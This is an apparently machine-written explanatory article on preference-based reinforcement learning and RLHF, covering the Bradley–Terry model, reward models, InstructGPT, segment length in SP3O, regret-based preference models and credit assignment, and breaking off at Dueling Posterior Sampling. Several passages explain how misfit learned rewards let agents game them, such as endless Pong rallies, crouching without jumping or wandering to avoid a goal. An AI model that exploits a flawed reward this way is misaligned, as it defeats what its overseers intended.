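# Learning from preference feedback: credit assignment, exploration, data needs and reuse of the reward model

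## How an agent is trained from comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) trains an agent, such as a robot, a program that plays video games or a language model, from judgements of which of two behaviours is better. These judgements usually come from people. In ordinary reinforcement learning, from which PbRL descends, a designer instead writes a formula that assigns a numerical reward to whatever the agent does, and the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible.

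Good reward formulas are hard to write. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for removing all the dirt. The robot detects dirt only by camera, so it gets the same reward for covering the dirt as for removing it. For other tasks, such as scrambling an egg, it isn't clear what the formula would look like. But people can often recognise the better of two attempts even if they could neither write the formula nor do the task themselves, and preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) only needs them to make these comparisons.

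In 2011, two groups independently introduced the idea of training an agent from comparisons, known as preference-based reinforcement learning, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). The term "reinforcement learning from human feedback" (RLHF) came later, and researchers have never agreed on the boundary between the two. The survey treats RLHF as the wider category because it also includes feedback such as corrections and written comments. Most people know RLHF as the form of the method used on language models. Nearly all later work builds on the version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which made the method work with large neural networks.

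### The vocabulary, on a robot that learns to flip

One of the things Christiano and colleagues taught was a backflip. The pupil was Hopper, a simulated robot with a single leg.

Hopper's *state* at any instant is the height and tilt of its body, the angles of its joints, and the speed at which all of these are changing. It then takes an *action*, here a set of forces at the joints, and the simulator computes the next state. The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions. It is usually a neural network, and training changes it.

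A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions in one run. A *segment* is a short stretch of a trajectory. If each step has a reward, the *return* of a trajectory or segment is the sum of its rewards, so a three-step segment with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 1.5 has a return of 3.

Christiano and colleagues thought it unclear how anyone would write a formula for the reward for a backflip, so they asked for 900 comparisons instead. These took less than an hour to collect, and from them the simulated robot Hopper learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat the flip.

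### Going round the loop

Their system has two neural networks, the policy and the *reward model*. The reward model takes a state and an action and returns a score, which stands in for the missing reward. Both networks start untrained on the task and improve together. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) describes the process as four repeating phases.

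In the first phase, the current policy acts and the program stores the trajectories without rewards. The policy starts out random, so the early trajectories show Hopper flailing about. Christiano and colleagues removed the standard rule that ends an episode when the robot falls over, because an agent can learn from that rule that falling is bad without any human feedback.

The program then cuts segments from the stored trajectories and shows them to a person in pairs, as clips one or two seconds long. The person can prefer either clip, call them equally good, or decline to compare them. The program discards the pairs that people decline to compare and stores the rest, each with a label that puts all its weight on the preferred clip or, for a tie, half on each. Most of the people in these experiments were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They took three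 to five seconds per pair on average.

The third phase fits the reward model to the stored comparisons, and this is where the mathematics comes in. The reward model produces scores, but the data consist of choices, so something has to connect the two. That something is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Write R(A) for the return of segment A according to the reward model, that is, the sum of its scores over the steps of A. The model assumes that the probability of a person preferring A to B is

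P(A ≻ B) = exp R(A) / ( exp R(A) + exp R(B) )

Dividing top and bottom by exp R(A) turns this into

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −(R(A) − R(B)) ) )

which is the logistic function of the difference between the two returns.

If the reward model gives A a return of 3 and B a return of 2, then exp 3 is about 20.1 and exp 2 is about 7.4. The model therefore predicts that a person will choose A with probability 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4), or about 73%. Returns of 103 and 102 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference between the returns. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

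The predicted probability that one segment is preferred depends only on the difference between the two segments' total scores. If the segments are equally long, adding the same constant to every step's score doesn't change that probability, so the comparisons don't determine the scores' zero point. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the scores to have a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation before training the policy on them.

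To fit the reward model, the program needs a measure of how badly it is doing. The usual measure, or *loss*, is the negative log-likelihood. For each comparison, take the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made, take its logarithm and change the sign. Written out for all the stored pairs, with μ(A) and μ(B) for the weights in the label, the total is

loss = − Σ [ μ(A) log P(A ≻ B) + μ(B) log P(B ≻ A) ]

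In the worked case, a person who prefers A adds −log 0.73, or 0.31, to the loss, and a person who prefers B adds −log 0.27, or 1.31. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total loss. An unexpected answer has a larger effect because the size of the loss gradient with respect to the gap between the two returns equals the probability the model gave to the other answer. It is 0.27 if the person prefers A, as expected, and 0.73 if the person prefers B.

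Yes-or-no choices can tell a model *how much* better one clip is than another because people choose inconsistently. If people saw the same pair a hundred times and chose A in 73 of them, the loss would be lowest with a reward gap of almost exactly 1. If they chose A every time, the loss would keep falling however wide the gap became, and only the other comparisons and the usual precautions against overfitting would limit the gap.

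The Bradley–Terry model rests on assumptions about people, and McKinney and colleagues call it a widely used approximation. It adds up the scores in a clip, so it assumes that people don't care when the good moments come. It also implies that people rarely make mistakes when the gap between two clips' scores is large, but tired contractors still do. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which lowers the prediction in the worked case from 0.73 to 0.71 and caps all predictions at 0.95. They also fitted several reward models, each on its own random resample of the comparisons, and used the average.

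The fourth phase is ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model's score as the reward. In principle any reinforcement learning algorithm will work. Most of those used for this purpose estimate the *advantage* of each action, meaning how much better it is than what the policy would do on average from the same state, and then make actions with a positive advantage more likely. The reward model keeps changing while the policy learns from it, so Christiano and colleagues chose algorithms that cope well with a changing reward.

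The improved policy then returns to the simulator and does things that no earlier policy did, which supplies new clips to compare. In the original system the phases run at the same time, and people provide labels at the highest rate at the start. The repetition matters because when Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the beginning of training, the reward model captured only part of the task. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies.

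Using a separate reward model saves human time. The agents needed far more experience than anyone could watch, so people gave feedback on less than 1% of it, while the reward model scored all of it. Kaufmann and colleagues note that developers can also test a reward model on its own, before any policy depends on it. Other methods skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly to fit the comparisons. These methods were rare for a long time and have come back mainly for language models.

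### The same loop on a language model

The best-known early application to language models is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built by training GPT-3 further. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. First, contractors wrote good answers to a range of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked several model answers to the same prompt, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings. Finally, they trained the language model against that reward model with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in one update.

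The second and third steps are the loop again, with the prompt as the state and the answer as the trajectory. The main change is in the reward. Hopper gets a score at every step, but the language model gets a single score for the finished answer, after which the episode ends. With x for the prompt, y₁ and y₂ for two answers, r for the reward model and σ for the logistic function, Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment*, write the Bradley–Terry model as

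P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

This is the earlier formula with one score where the sum used to be. The loss is the same as well.

| | Simulated robot | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | position and motion of the body | the prompt |
| What people compare | two clips of one or two seconds | two or more complete answers |
| Where the two behaviours start | usually in different states | from the same prompt |
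| Score from the reward model | one at every step | one at the end |
| Policy at the outset | random | already imitates good answers |

It is possible to look at the language model more finely. Each token (a word or piece of a word) is then an action, and the state is the prompt plus the text so far. This finer view is needed for one part of the method, a penalty at each token for drifting away from the model that the first step produced. What the training maximises is, on average over prompts and answers,

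r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here π is the policy in training, π₀ is the model from the first step, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If π is much more likely than π₀ to give an answer, that answer needs a correspondingly higher score to offset the penalty. The penalty is included because a policy optimized too strongly for the reward model's score can produce answers that score high but that people don't like.

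Ouyang and colleagues say that collecting comparisons and training the policy can alternate indefinitely, with new comparisons of the latest policy's answers each round. In practice, most of their comparisons were of answers from models trained only by imitation, and a smaller part were of answers from models already trained with PPO. So the language model went through far fewer rounds than Hopper did.

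### Four difficulties

In their survey of AI alignment, Ji and colleagues briefly name four difficulties of PbRL, citing an earlier work for each. The difficulties arise at different points in the training loop.

Credit assignment is a problem in the third phase, when the reward model is fitted. A person judges a whole clip, and the algorithm has to work out which states or actions were responsible. Wirth and colleagues call this the temporal credit assignment problem. The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't solve it by itself, because it contains only the sum of the rewards in a clip. A return of 3 over thirty steps could come from a reward of 0.1 at each step, or from a reward of 3 at the moment of take-off and 0 at every other step.

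Ji and colleagues cite the same survey for the exploration of preferences. This difficulty comes up earlier, while the policy is producing behaviour and the program is choosing pairs to show. An agent has to learn both how the world responds to its actions and what the person wants, and it can learn what the person wants only from behaviour that somebody sees. For example, if Hopper never leaves the ground, a person who likes flips has no chance to express that preference.

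The third item is a possible need for "massive data" in the second phase, where every comparison takes somebody's time. The citation is to Ouyang and colleagues, who trained their reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts.

The last difficulty arises only after the loop has finished, if a developer freezes the reward model and trains a new agent on it from scratch, perhaps with a better algorithm or a different network. McKinney and colleagues call the agent that learned alongside the reward model the *sampler* and the new one the *relearner*, and they report cases in which the sampler did well and the relearner did badly. Ji and colleagues cite them for "the inability to use the learned preference model for retraining". By "preference model" they mean the reward model, which Wirth and colleagues call a utility function.

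## Choosing what people compare

People compared clips of one or two seconds to train Hopper and whole answers to train InstructGPT. A designer could also ask people to compare single actions or states. The smaller the unit, the more the person has to know about what will happen next. Larger units are easier to judge, but the algorithm then has to infer which part of the behaviour the person liked.

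### Actions, states and trajectories

Wirth and colleagues distinguish three types of feedback. An *action preference* compares two actions in the same state. With Hopper crouching, for example, the person would choose between two sets of joint forces. To answer usefully, they would have to know how the next few seconds turn out in each case. They could instead judge just the immediate effect, but such judgements hold for one state at a time, and it is unclear how to trade them off against judgements about other states. If the person does know the long-term outcome, the algorithm only has to pick the preferred action in each state and generalise to states that nobody judged. In 2012, Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues made the person's task easier by following each action with sample runs of a known policy, so that the person could look at the outcomes instead of imagining them.

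A *state preference* compares two situations, such as Hopper upright in mid-air and Hopper tipping forward on the ground. It means that some action in the better state is preferable to every action in the worse one. The person no longer has to compare joint forces, but still has to foresee what the agent can achieve from each situation. The algorithm needs information about which actions lead to which states before it can turn these judgements into a policy. If people judge only how good each state is at that moment, their judgements also don't establish whether one visit to the best state is worth more than several visits to a fairly good one.

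A *trajectory preference* is the least demanding type for the person, who watches two complete attempts and picks the better one. This type is the most widely used, and the algorithm must do all the credit assignment. It is also the most general, since a single action in a given state is a trajectory with one step.

Trajectories are harder to compare if they start from different states. If Hopper begins one run standing and another falling, someone who prefers the first run may be responding to the policy or only to the better start. In 2017, Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could deal with this problem. Language-model training avoids it because both answers follow the same prompt. But clips from the middle of a robot's episodes usually start in different states, and the standard Bradley–Terry formula does not account for this difference.

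### How long a segment should be

Segments are a compromise between single actions and whole trajectories. Their main advantage is that a person can give more answers for the same amount of viewing. Someone who compares two 1,000-step episodes watches 2,000 steps of footage and gives one answer. The same footage cut into 50-step segments makes 40 segments, or 20 pairs, which yield 20 answers. The person has to make more decisions, but each is simpler.

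However, a short clip may end before the consequences of the actions appear. If a clip of Hopper ends at take-off, the person has to guess whether it will land successfully. Very short clips therefore have the same problem as action preferences.

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) express this trade-off as a formula in *SP3O*. Their algorithm, segment pairwise proximal policy optimisation (SP3O), trains a policy directly from comparisons of segments, without a reward model.

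Each round of SP3O starts by running a *reference policy*, which is a copy of the current policy. The program cuts the resulting episodes into segments of L steps and draws pairs at random. Several judges compare each pair. If a share p of them prefer segment A to segment B, the program runs the Bradley–Terry formula backwards to estimate how much better A is:

D(A, B) = log( p / (1 − p) )

If 73% of the judges choose A, D is about 1, which is the same correspondence as in the earlier worked case.

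The program now needs the *policy gradient*, the direction in which to change the policy's weights so that its expected return rises fastest. It has footage only of the reference policy, so it uses *importance sampling*: it weights each segment by how much more or less likely another policy would be to take the same actions. For a policy π and a segment A, the weight is

w(π, A) = product over the steps of A of π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)

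If π is 10% more likely than the reference policy to take each of five actions, the weight is 1.1⁵, or about 1.6. Write J(π) for a policy's expected return. The estimated improvement of the new policy over the previous one is then

J(π_new) − J(π_old) ≈ average over pairs of D(A, B) · w(π_new, A) · w(π_old, B)

Because the old policy doesn't change during this step, the gradient of the difference is the gradient of J(π_new). A win for A makes every action in A more likely, and a loss makes every action in A less likely. The program uses each pair in both orders, so it updates both the winner's actions and the loser's. A product of many ratios can become very large or very small, so SP3O uses PPO's clipping, which here removes the incentive to push the ratio at any step outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2.

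Assmus and colleagues prove that this gives the right direction on average. The gradient from segments equals the gradient from full trajectories up to a constant, 1/(1 − γ^L), where γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that multiplies a reward for every step of delay. The proof requires that the current policy equal the reference policy, that the program sample earlier segments more often to match the discounting, and that the judges consider what would happen after the segment ends. The segments can start in different states. A segment that starts in a good state gets undeserved credit, but this cancels out over many pairs because the actions in the segment didn't cause the good start.

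People's guesses about what happens after a segment will be wrong to some extent. Let ν be the largest possible error in such a guess and N the number of steps that the judges watch per update. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then with probability 1 − δ the error in the estimated value of the policy is at most

(1 / (1 − γ)) · √( L · log(2/δ) / N ) + γ^(L−1) · ν

The first term grows with L because the same footage yields fewer long segments, which makes the average noisier. The second term shrinks with L because the judges' guesses then concern a later, more heavily discounted future. For example, with γ = 0.99, N = 90,000, δ = 0.05 and ν = 20, the highest possible return is 100, and the bound is 20.6 for one-step segments, 16.7 for 50 steps, 11.8 for 200 steps and 20.2 for 1,000 steps, so it is high at both extremes. If the judges were better at guessing the future, shorter segments would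 be best.

### Testing SP3O

Assmus and colleagues tested SP3O on three simulated robots called Ant, HalfCheetah and Swimmer. They compared it with three other methods that use no reward model and need comparisons of full trajectories. Online DPO and P3O adjust the policy directly to fit new comparisons, while ZPG perturbs the policy at random and uses feedback on which version does better. They ran each method for 100 updates, with 10 episodes per update, and repeated every setting with 100 random seeds.

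SP3O did relatively better as the episodes got longer. On Swimmer, its average reward per step rose with episode length, while the other three methods got worse. On HalfCheetah, SP3O and P3O held steady and the other two declined. The result was less clear on Ant, where Online DPO also improved with length. In the longest episodes, SP3O beat all three other methods on every robot with at least one of the segment lengths tried (5, 20 and 50 steps), but trying three lengths gave it more chances to win.

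A separate test on HalfCheetah supports the trade-off in the formula. The researchers tried eight segment lengths from 5 to 40 steps at six viewing budgets, with 4,000 seeds. The best length rose steadily with the budget. The bound predicts this because more footage reduces the noise, which makes longer segments practical.

These results may not hold with human judges. The judge was a program that knew the true rewards, and it predicted what would happen after a segment by looking up the rest of that episode, which a person watching a short clip can't do. The researchers also gave every trajectory method except ZPG the same amount of footage as SP3O, but SP3O received more answers. Ten episodes make 45 pairs, or 90,000 steps of footage if each episode lasts 1,000 steps. The same footage makes 900 pairs of 50-step segments. The simulated judge voted 50 times on each pair, so SP3O received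 45,000 votes per update and 4.5 million over training, compared with 225,000 over training for P3O. Hopper's backflip took 900 comparisons. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that SP3O needs extensive feedback throughout training and suits only tasks where feedback is easy to get. They also didn't test it against a method with a reward model, so the results don't show whether leaving out the reward model is an advantage.

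The second experiment tuned GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, to write less toxic text. At each step the model wrote two continuations of up to 64 tokens for each of eight prompts. Online DPO and P3O compared whole continuations, while SP3O split them into sentences and compared those. The judge was again a program, Detoxify, which rates toxicity from 0 to 1. A text counted as preferred if its score was at least 0.05 lower than the other's. After 2,000 steps with five seeds, SP3O achieved lower toxicity than Online DPO for the same drift from the original model, but did about as well as P3O. With continuations of 128 and 256 tokens, SP3O reached low toxicity in fewer steps than the other two methods, but the balance between toxicity and drift stayed much the same.

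Toxicity is a favourable case for short segments because a reader can usually recognise a toxic sentence on its own. A single sentence of a proof is much harder to judge without seeing what follows. The experiment also doesn't test people's guesses about what comes next, because Detoxify rated each sentence in isolation.

### What people judge in a segment

The bound assumes that people consider what would happen after a clip ends. The standard reward model instead assumes that they compare clips only by *partial return* R, the sum of the rewards within a clip.

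An alternative is that people judge how good the decisions were. W. Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed this in 2022, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. Let V\*(s) be the best expected return that any policy could get from state s, and Q\*(s, a) the best it could get after taking action a there. The *regret* of a step is V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a), the expected return that the action gives away. It is zero for the best action and positive for any other. The regret of a segment is the sum over its steps. The model puts it into the Bradley–Terry formula with the sign reversed, because less regret is better:

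P(A ≻ B) = σ( regret(B) − regret(A) )

If the results of actions are certain, the sum simplifies to V\*(first state) − (R + V\*(last state)). This compares the outcome with the value of the starting position, so an agent isn't blamed for a bad start or praised for a good one.

The model behind SP3O lies between these two. It adds to the partial return an estimate of the reward that *the policy being watched* would collect afterwards. Assmus and colleagues argue that this requires less of people than regret does, because a viewer may not know the best policy but can extrapolate from the behaviour on screen.

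*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with an agent that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Suppose two segments start 5 steps from the goal and last two steps each, one moving towards the goal and the other away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that people will choose each of them half the time. The segment that moves towards the goal ends 3 steps away, so its total can still be −2 − 3 = −5. That is the best possible total from the starting point, so its regret is 0. The other segment ends 7 steps away, so its best total is −2 − 7 = −9 and its regret is 4. The regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the segment that moves towards the goal.

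Ignoring discounting, SP3O's model gives the same 98% if the policy would head straight for the goal after the clip. But if the policy is so poor that it would wander until time ran out after either clip, the future rewards are equal and the prediction drops to 50%.

Regret and SP3O's model differ on a second pair of segments. This time, the segment that moves towards the goal starts 10 steps from it, and the one that moves away starts only 3 steps from it.

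| Predicted share of people who prefer the segment moving towards the goal | Same start | Moving towards from 10 steps, away from 3 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 50% | 50% |
| Regret | 98% | 98% |
| SP3O's model, with a competent policy | 98% | 5% |

In the second pair, the agent that moves away makes worse decisions but is still closer to the goal at the end. People's preference may depend on whether they think they are judging the driving or the final position.

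The available evidence favours regret over partial return as a model of people's preferences. Knox and colleagues report that in their 2022 work the regret model fitted a set of human preferences better and needed fewer comparisons to learn from. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, a later paper by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, describes three experiments in simple grid worlds where people with no special instructions compared short paths that started in the same place. The path with less regret matched 69% to 73% of their answers, and the path with the higher partial return matched 54% to 60%. In another experiment, where most pairs of paths started from different places, the path with less regret matched only 56%. This suggests that people find it difficult to allow for different starts, although the question and the recruitment also differed.

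### Fitting the wrong model

If people judge by regret, most reward models rest on a wrong assumption, yet they often work well. Knox and colleagues explain this by noting that the regret model and the partial-return model both add up a quantity over the steps and compare the totals. Fitting finds the per-step quantity that best explains the choices. If people choose by regret, that quantity is the advantage under the best policy, A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), and the developer mistakes it for the reward.

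The mistake is harmless if the fit is perfect. The best action in every state scores 0 and every other action scores less, so an agent that maximises the total chooses the same actions as it would with the true reward. It also learns faster, because each action's score already includes the long-term consequences. Knox and colleagues confirmed this in 100 simulated grid worlds with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. However, the agent doesn't need reinforcement learning here, since it could take the highest-scoring action in each state.

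The harm comes from errors in the fit, in tasks where the agent's behaviour affects how long an episode lasts. Because the comparisons don't fix the zero point of the scores, the best actions around some loop may score +0.1 instead of 0. The agent can then go round the loop for ever, collecting points without finishing the task. If every loop has a negative total, the agent ends the episode even when it would do better to carry on. Over 1,080 training runs, the sign of the best loop's total strongly predicted when the mistaken reward did worse than choosing the highest-scoring action. This can't happen when episodes have a fixed length, which Knox and colleagues suspect is partly why researchers so often fix the length.

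They also tried to reduce the bias by letting some segments run past the end of the episode, adding steps worth 0 in a final state. In 30 grid worlds this moved the best action's score closer to 0 and made a large difference to performance, but it didn't remove the bias completely. A program generated all the preferences in these experiments from regret, so the results show the effects of the mismatch, not how people choose.

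For language models, it mostly doesn't matter whether people judge by partial return or regret. In the usual set-up, a whole answer is one action, training doesn't count later rewards, and the best policy is to give the highest-scoring answer. Choosing the highest-scoring action is also the right way to use an advantage, so the algorithm is the same in both cases. The difference could matter again if developers train on conversations of several turns and add up the scores.

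### Changing how people answer

A developer who thinks that people judge by regret could fit the regret model instead. That takes more computation, because V\* depends on the reward and the program has to estimate it again whenever the reward model changes. In a paper first posted in January 2025 and revised in April 2026, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead kept the preference model fixed and changed how people answered.

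Their participants judged short paths of a delivery van on a grid. A move normally cost 1 point, a coin was worth 1, the destination 50, and hitting a sheep cost 50. Everyone learned these rules first, so the researchers knew the true reward and could calculate the partial return and regret of every path. They tried three ways of steering people towards one model or the other, each against a control group:

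- They displayed each path's partial return or regret next to it. This is only a proof of concept, since in real use nobody knows the true reward.
- They taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and let them practise with feedback. A follow-up tested whether the training carried over to a new task, set in space and with different rewards.
- They changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" The others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

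The table gives the percentage of answers that the intended model predicted, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

| Method | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | 39–43 | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
| Training | 10 | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
| Training, then a new task | 10 | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |
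| Changing the question | 9 | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

Displaying the quantity and training people on the same task both shifted preferences towards the intended model, whether partial return or regret. Changing the question had a smaller effect, and only for partial return. Training people to use regret didn't carry over to the new task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to fatigue, and participants trained on regret did find it harder to focus than those trained on partial return. But the control group already followed regret fairly closely, which left less room for improvement. In another follow-up, with tunnels that sent the van to a random place, neither of two reworded questions produced a significant shift towards its intended model.

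People who learned to judge by regret also agreed with their rule more than people who learned to judge by partial return, with average ratings of 6.3 and 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7. So training people to use partial return partly means teaching them to answer against their own judgement.

The interventions are meant to improve the learned rewards, and most of them did. Reward models fitted to the influenced answers led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those fitted to the control group's answers. The main exception was training people to use partial return and then testing them on the same task. Their answers matched the partial-return model much better, but the learned rewards were worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' explanation is that the partial-return model doesn't fully determine the reward. In their conclusion, they write that all the training improved the learned rewards,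 but their table of results contradicts this.

The groups were small, and the researchers had excluded many participants for poor understanding or inattention (19 of 49 in the training experiment and 33 of 60 in the wording experiment). The participants could also calculate from an explicit list of points, which someone judging a backflip doesn't have. Nobody has yet tested whether similar training would help in that case.

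## Dividing one preference among many steps

The *temporal credit assignment problem* is to work out which steps of a behaviour were responsible for a preference. Wirth and colleagues compare it to delayed reward in ordinary reinforcement learning, where an agent may score a point long after the move that won it.

Credit assignment comes up twice in the training loop. First, the program fits per-step rewards to judgements on whole segments. Then, as the policy trains on those rewards, the algorithm has to identify which earlier actions led to them. Suppose a five-step clip shows Hopper crouching, pushing off, leaving the ground, turning over and landing, and the person likes it because Hopper got into the air. A good reward model would put the reward on the third step. Reinforcement learning would still teach the policy to crouch, even though the crouch itself has no reward, because crouching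 leads to a rewarded step. Standard algorithms are built for this delayed-reward problem. Fitting the per-step rewards is harder, because the comparisons may not contain enough information to determine them.

### Many rewards fit the same answer

Suppose the person prefers this clip to one of Hopper lying on the ground, which has a return of 0. Here are three ways of dividing a return of 5 among the steps:

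| | Crouch | Push off | Leave the ground | Turn over | Land |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit to leaving the ground | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal credit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Credit to the crouch | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the sum, so all three predict a 99.3% chance that the person chooses the flip and have the same loss. The gradient also pushes the scores of all five steps up by the same amount, whichever step the person cared about.

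The three reward models give different returns for other clips. If Hopper crouches and then falls over, and the remaining steps earn nothing, the returns are 0, 1 and 5. An agent trained on the third model could earn 5 points per step by crouching and never jumping.

In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) describe this as a mismatch between how a reward model is trained and how it is used. Training constrains the total score for a segment, but the policy then uses the scores of single steps. They argue that this mismatch, along with the lack of detailed labels, contributes to the problem. Their evidence is that the same learned function made much better predictions when they applied it to whole segments.

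More comparisons can show which reward model is right if the same steps appear in different combinations. Comparing the crouch-and-fall clip with the clip of Hopper lying down would distinguish the three reward models, which predict a 50%, 73% and 99.3% chance that the crouch is preferred. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the choice probabilities for all possible pairs of trajectory fragments determine the reward of every transition that can occur. But the pairs have to include unusual ones, such as a single transition against an empty trajectory.

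If people compare only whole trajectories, the per-step rewards can remain ambiguous even with unlimited data. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) explains that this needn't matter, because the choice probabilities still determine the return of every trajectory, up to a shared constant, and the best policy depends only on the returns. Two reward functions that give every trajectory the same return therefore have the same best policy, however differently they divide the credit among steps. The danger in practice is that two reward functions match on the few hundred clips that people judged but differ on the behaviour that the policy tries next.

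These results also depend on people being inconsistent, since the size of a difference is inferred from how often people make each choice. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that can take 0 for certain or gamble, with equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10. A person who judges outcomes and never makes a mistake will prefer the prize to the safe option, and the safe option to the loss, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so their answers don't show whether to gamble.

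Noise in people's answers solves this in principle, but it may require a huge number of them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person would choose the safe option over a prize of 9 about 12 times in 100,000, and over a prize of 11 about twice.

The same thing can happen without gambling. Suppose an agent can quit for a penalty of 3 or reach the end in two steps with a penalty of 1 each. A consistent person who compares single steps will always prefer one of these steps to quitting. They would also prefer a step with a penalty of 2, even though two such steps add up to 4, which is worse than quitting. Knox and colleagues give a rule for constructing tasks like this for any fixed segment length.

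### The missing zero point

Comparisons between segments of equal length can't determine the zero point of the scores, because adding the same constant to every step leaves the difference between the two returns unchanged. More comparisons don't remove this ambiguity, and neither does noise in people's answers.

If all episodes have the same length, the constant is harmless because it raises every policy's return equally. It matters when the agent can affect how long an episode lasts. For example, suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal 5 steps away, with a limit of 100 steps. Going straight to the goal scores −5, and wandering until time runs out scores −100. A reward that is 2 points higher at every step fits the comparisons equally well, but with it, going straight to the goal scores +5 and wandering scores +100, so the best policy is to avoid the goal.

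Christiano and colleagues rescaled the scores to a mean of zero, which sets a zero point without evidence that it is the right one. In this task, rescaling would turn a reward of −1 at every step into 0, and the agent would have no reason to reach the goal. Their agents avoided the problem because the episodes didn't end early. Knox and colleagues encountered it in grid worlds where episodes could end early. Without a correction, the partial-return model did "catastrophically" badly there with both simulated and human preferences.

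Comparisons can identify the zero point only if the constant doesn't cancel. Suppose one two-step segment reaches the goal on its first step and then stays in the final state for a step, where the reward is 0 by definition. Another segment is still on the way to the goal for both steps. With the true rewards, the first has a return of −1 and the second −2. Adding 2 to the reward for every step except the one in the final state changes the returns to +1 and +2, which reverses the predicted preference. It therefore helps to let some segments run past the end of an episode, or to compare whole episodes of different lengths. The regret model has no such ambiguity, because a constant that changes the best policy also changes the regret.

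### Scoring states, trajectories or steps

A designer can avoid part of the credit assignment problem by learning a different kind of utility function. Wirth and colleagues distinguish three kinds, which differ in what they score and in how well they transfer to a new task.

A *value-based utility* scores a state by how well things should go from there if the agent behaves optimally. Methods that learn this utility use preferences between states and assume that people judge states by their long-term prospects, so the person does the credit assignment. The agent then chooses the action whose next state has the highest score on average. It can calculate this average exactly only if it knows how likely each action is to lead to each state, and if the number of states is manageable.

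These scores are hard to transfer because they depend on a particular optimal policy. If Hopper's body became heavier, a crouch that used to lead to a flip might lead to a fall. The crouch's old score would then be wrong, even though the person still likes flips.

A *return-based utility* scores the whole trajectory without dividing credit among its steps. The program describes each trajectory by a small set of features, such as the greatest height reached, and learns how much each one matters. It then searches for a policy whose trajectories score well. This assumes that the features capture what people care about. Designers usually choose them for one domain, although Riad Akrour and colleagues generated them automatically by grouping similar states and recording the share of time the agent spent in each group. Because single steps have no score, developers can't use standard algorithms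 that need one. The utility also transfers only to tasks where the same features make sense.

A *reward-based utility* scores the immediate quality of an action in a state, and the scores add up to the utility of the trajectory. The standard reward model works this way. The developer can then use ordinary reinforcement learning, but the program has to solve the credit assignment problem explicitly. This approach also assumes that the person's judgement is a sum of separate scores for the steps.

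In return, the scores don't depend on how the environment responds to actions, so Wirth and colleagues consider them easy to transfer and often simpler to learn. For example, a heavier Hopper could keep the same reward for being upside down in mid-air and learn a new way to get there.

However, a learned reward function may not transfer as well as a correct one. The relearners that McKinney and colleagues tested sometimes did badly even when the task had not changed. Also, if people judge by regret, the fitted scores are advantages under the best policy, which depend on how the environment works. A utility that looks reward-based would then be about as hard to transfer as a value-based one.

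In 2013, Christian Wirth and Johannes Fürnkranz took another approach and estimated credit as a probability. If two trajectories pass through some of the same states but take different actions there, some of those actions may explain the preference. Their algorithm calculates how likely each action is to be responsible. A later version needs fewer comparisons because it assumes that every step contributed equally to the return, which is like choosing the equal-credit row for Hopper in advance. Wirth and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks don't fit this assumption.

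### Dueling Posterior Sampling

A program can track its uncertainty about how to divide the credit instead of committing to one division. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) does this with Bayesian linear regression.

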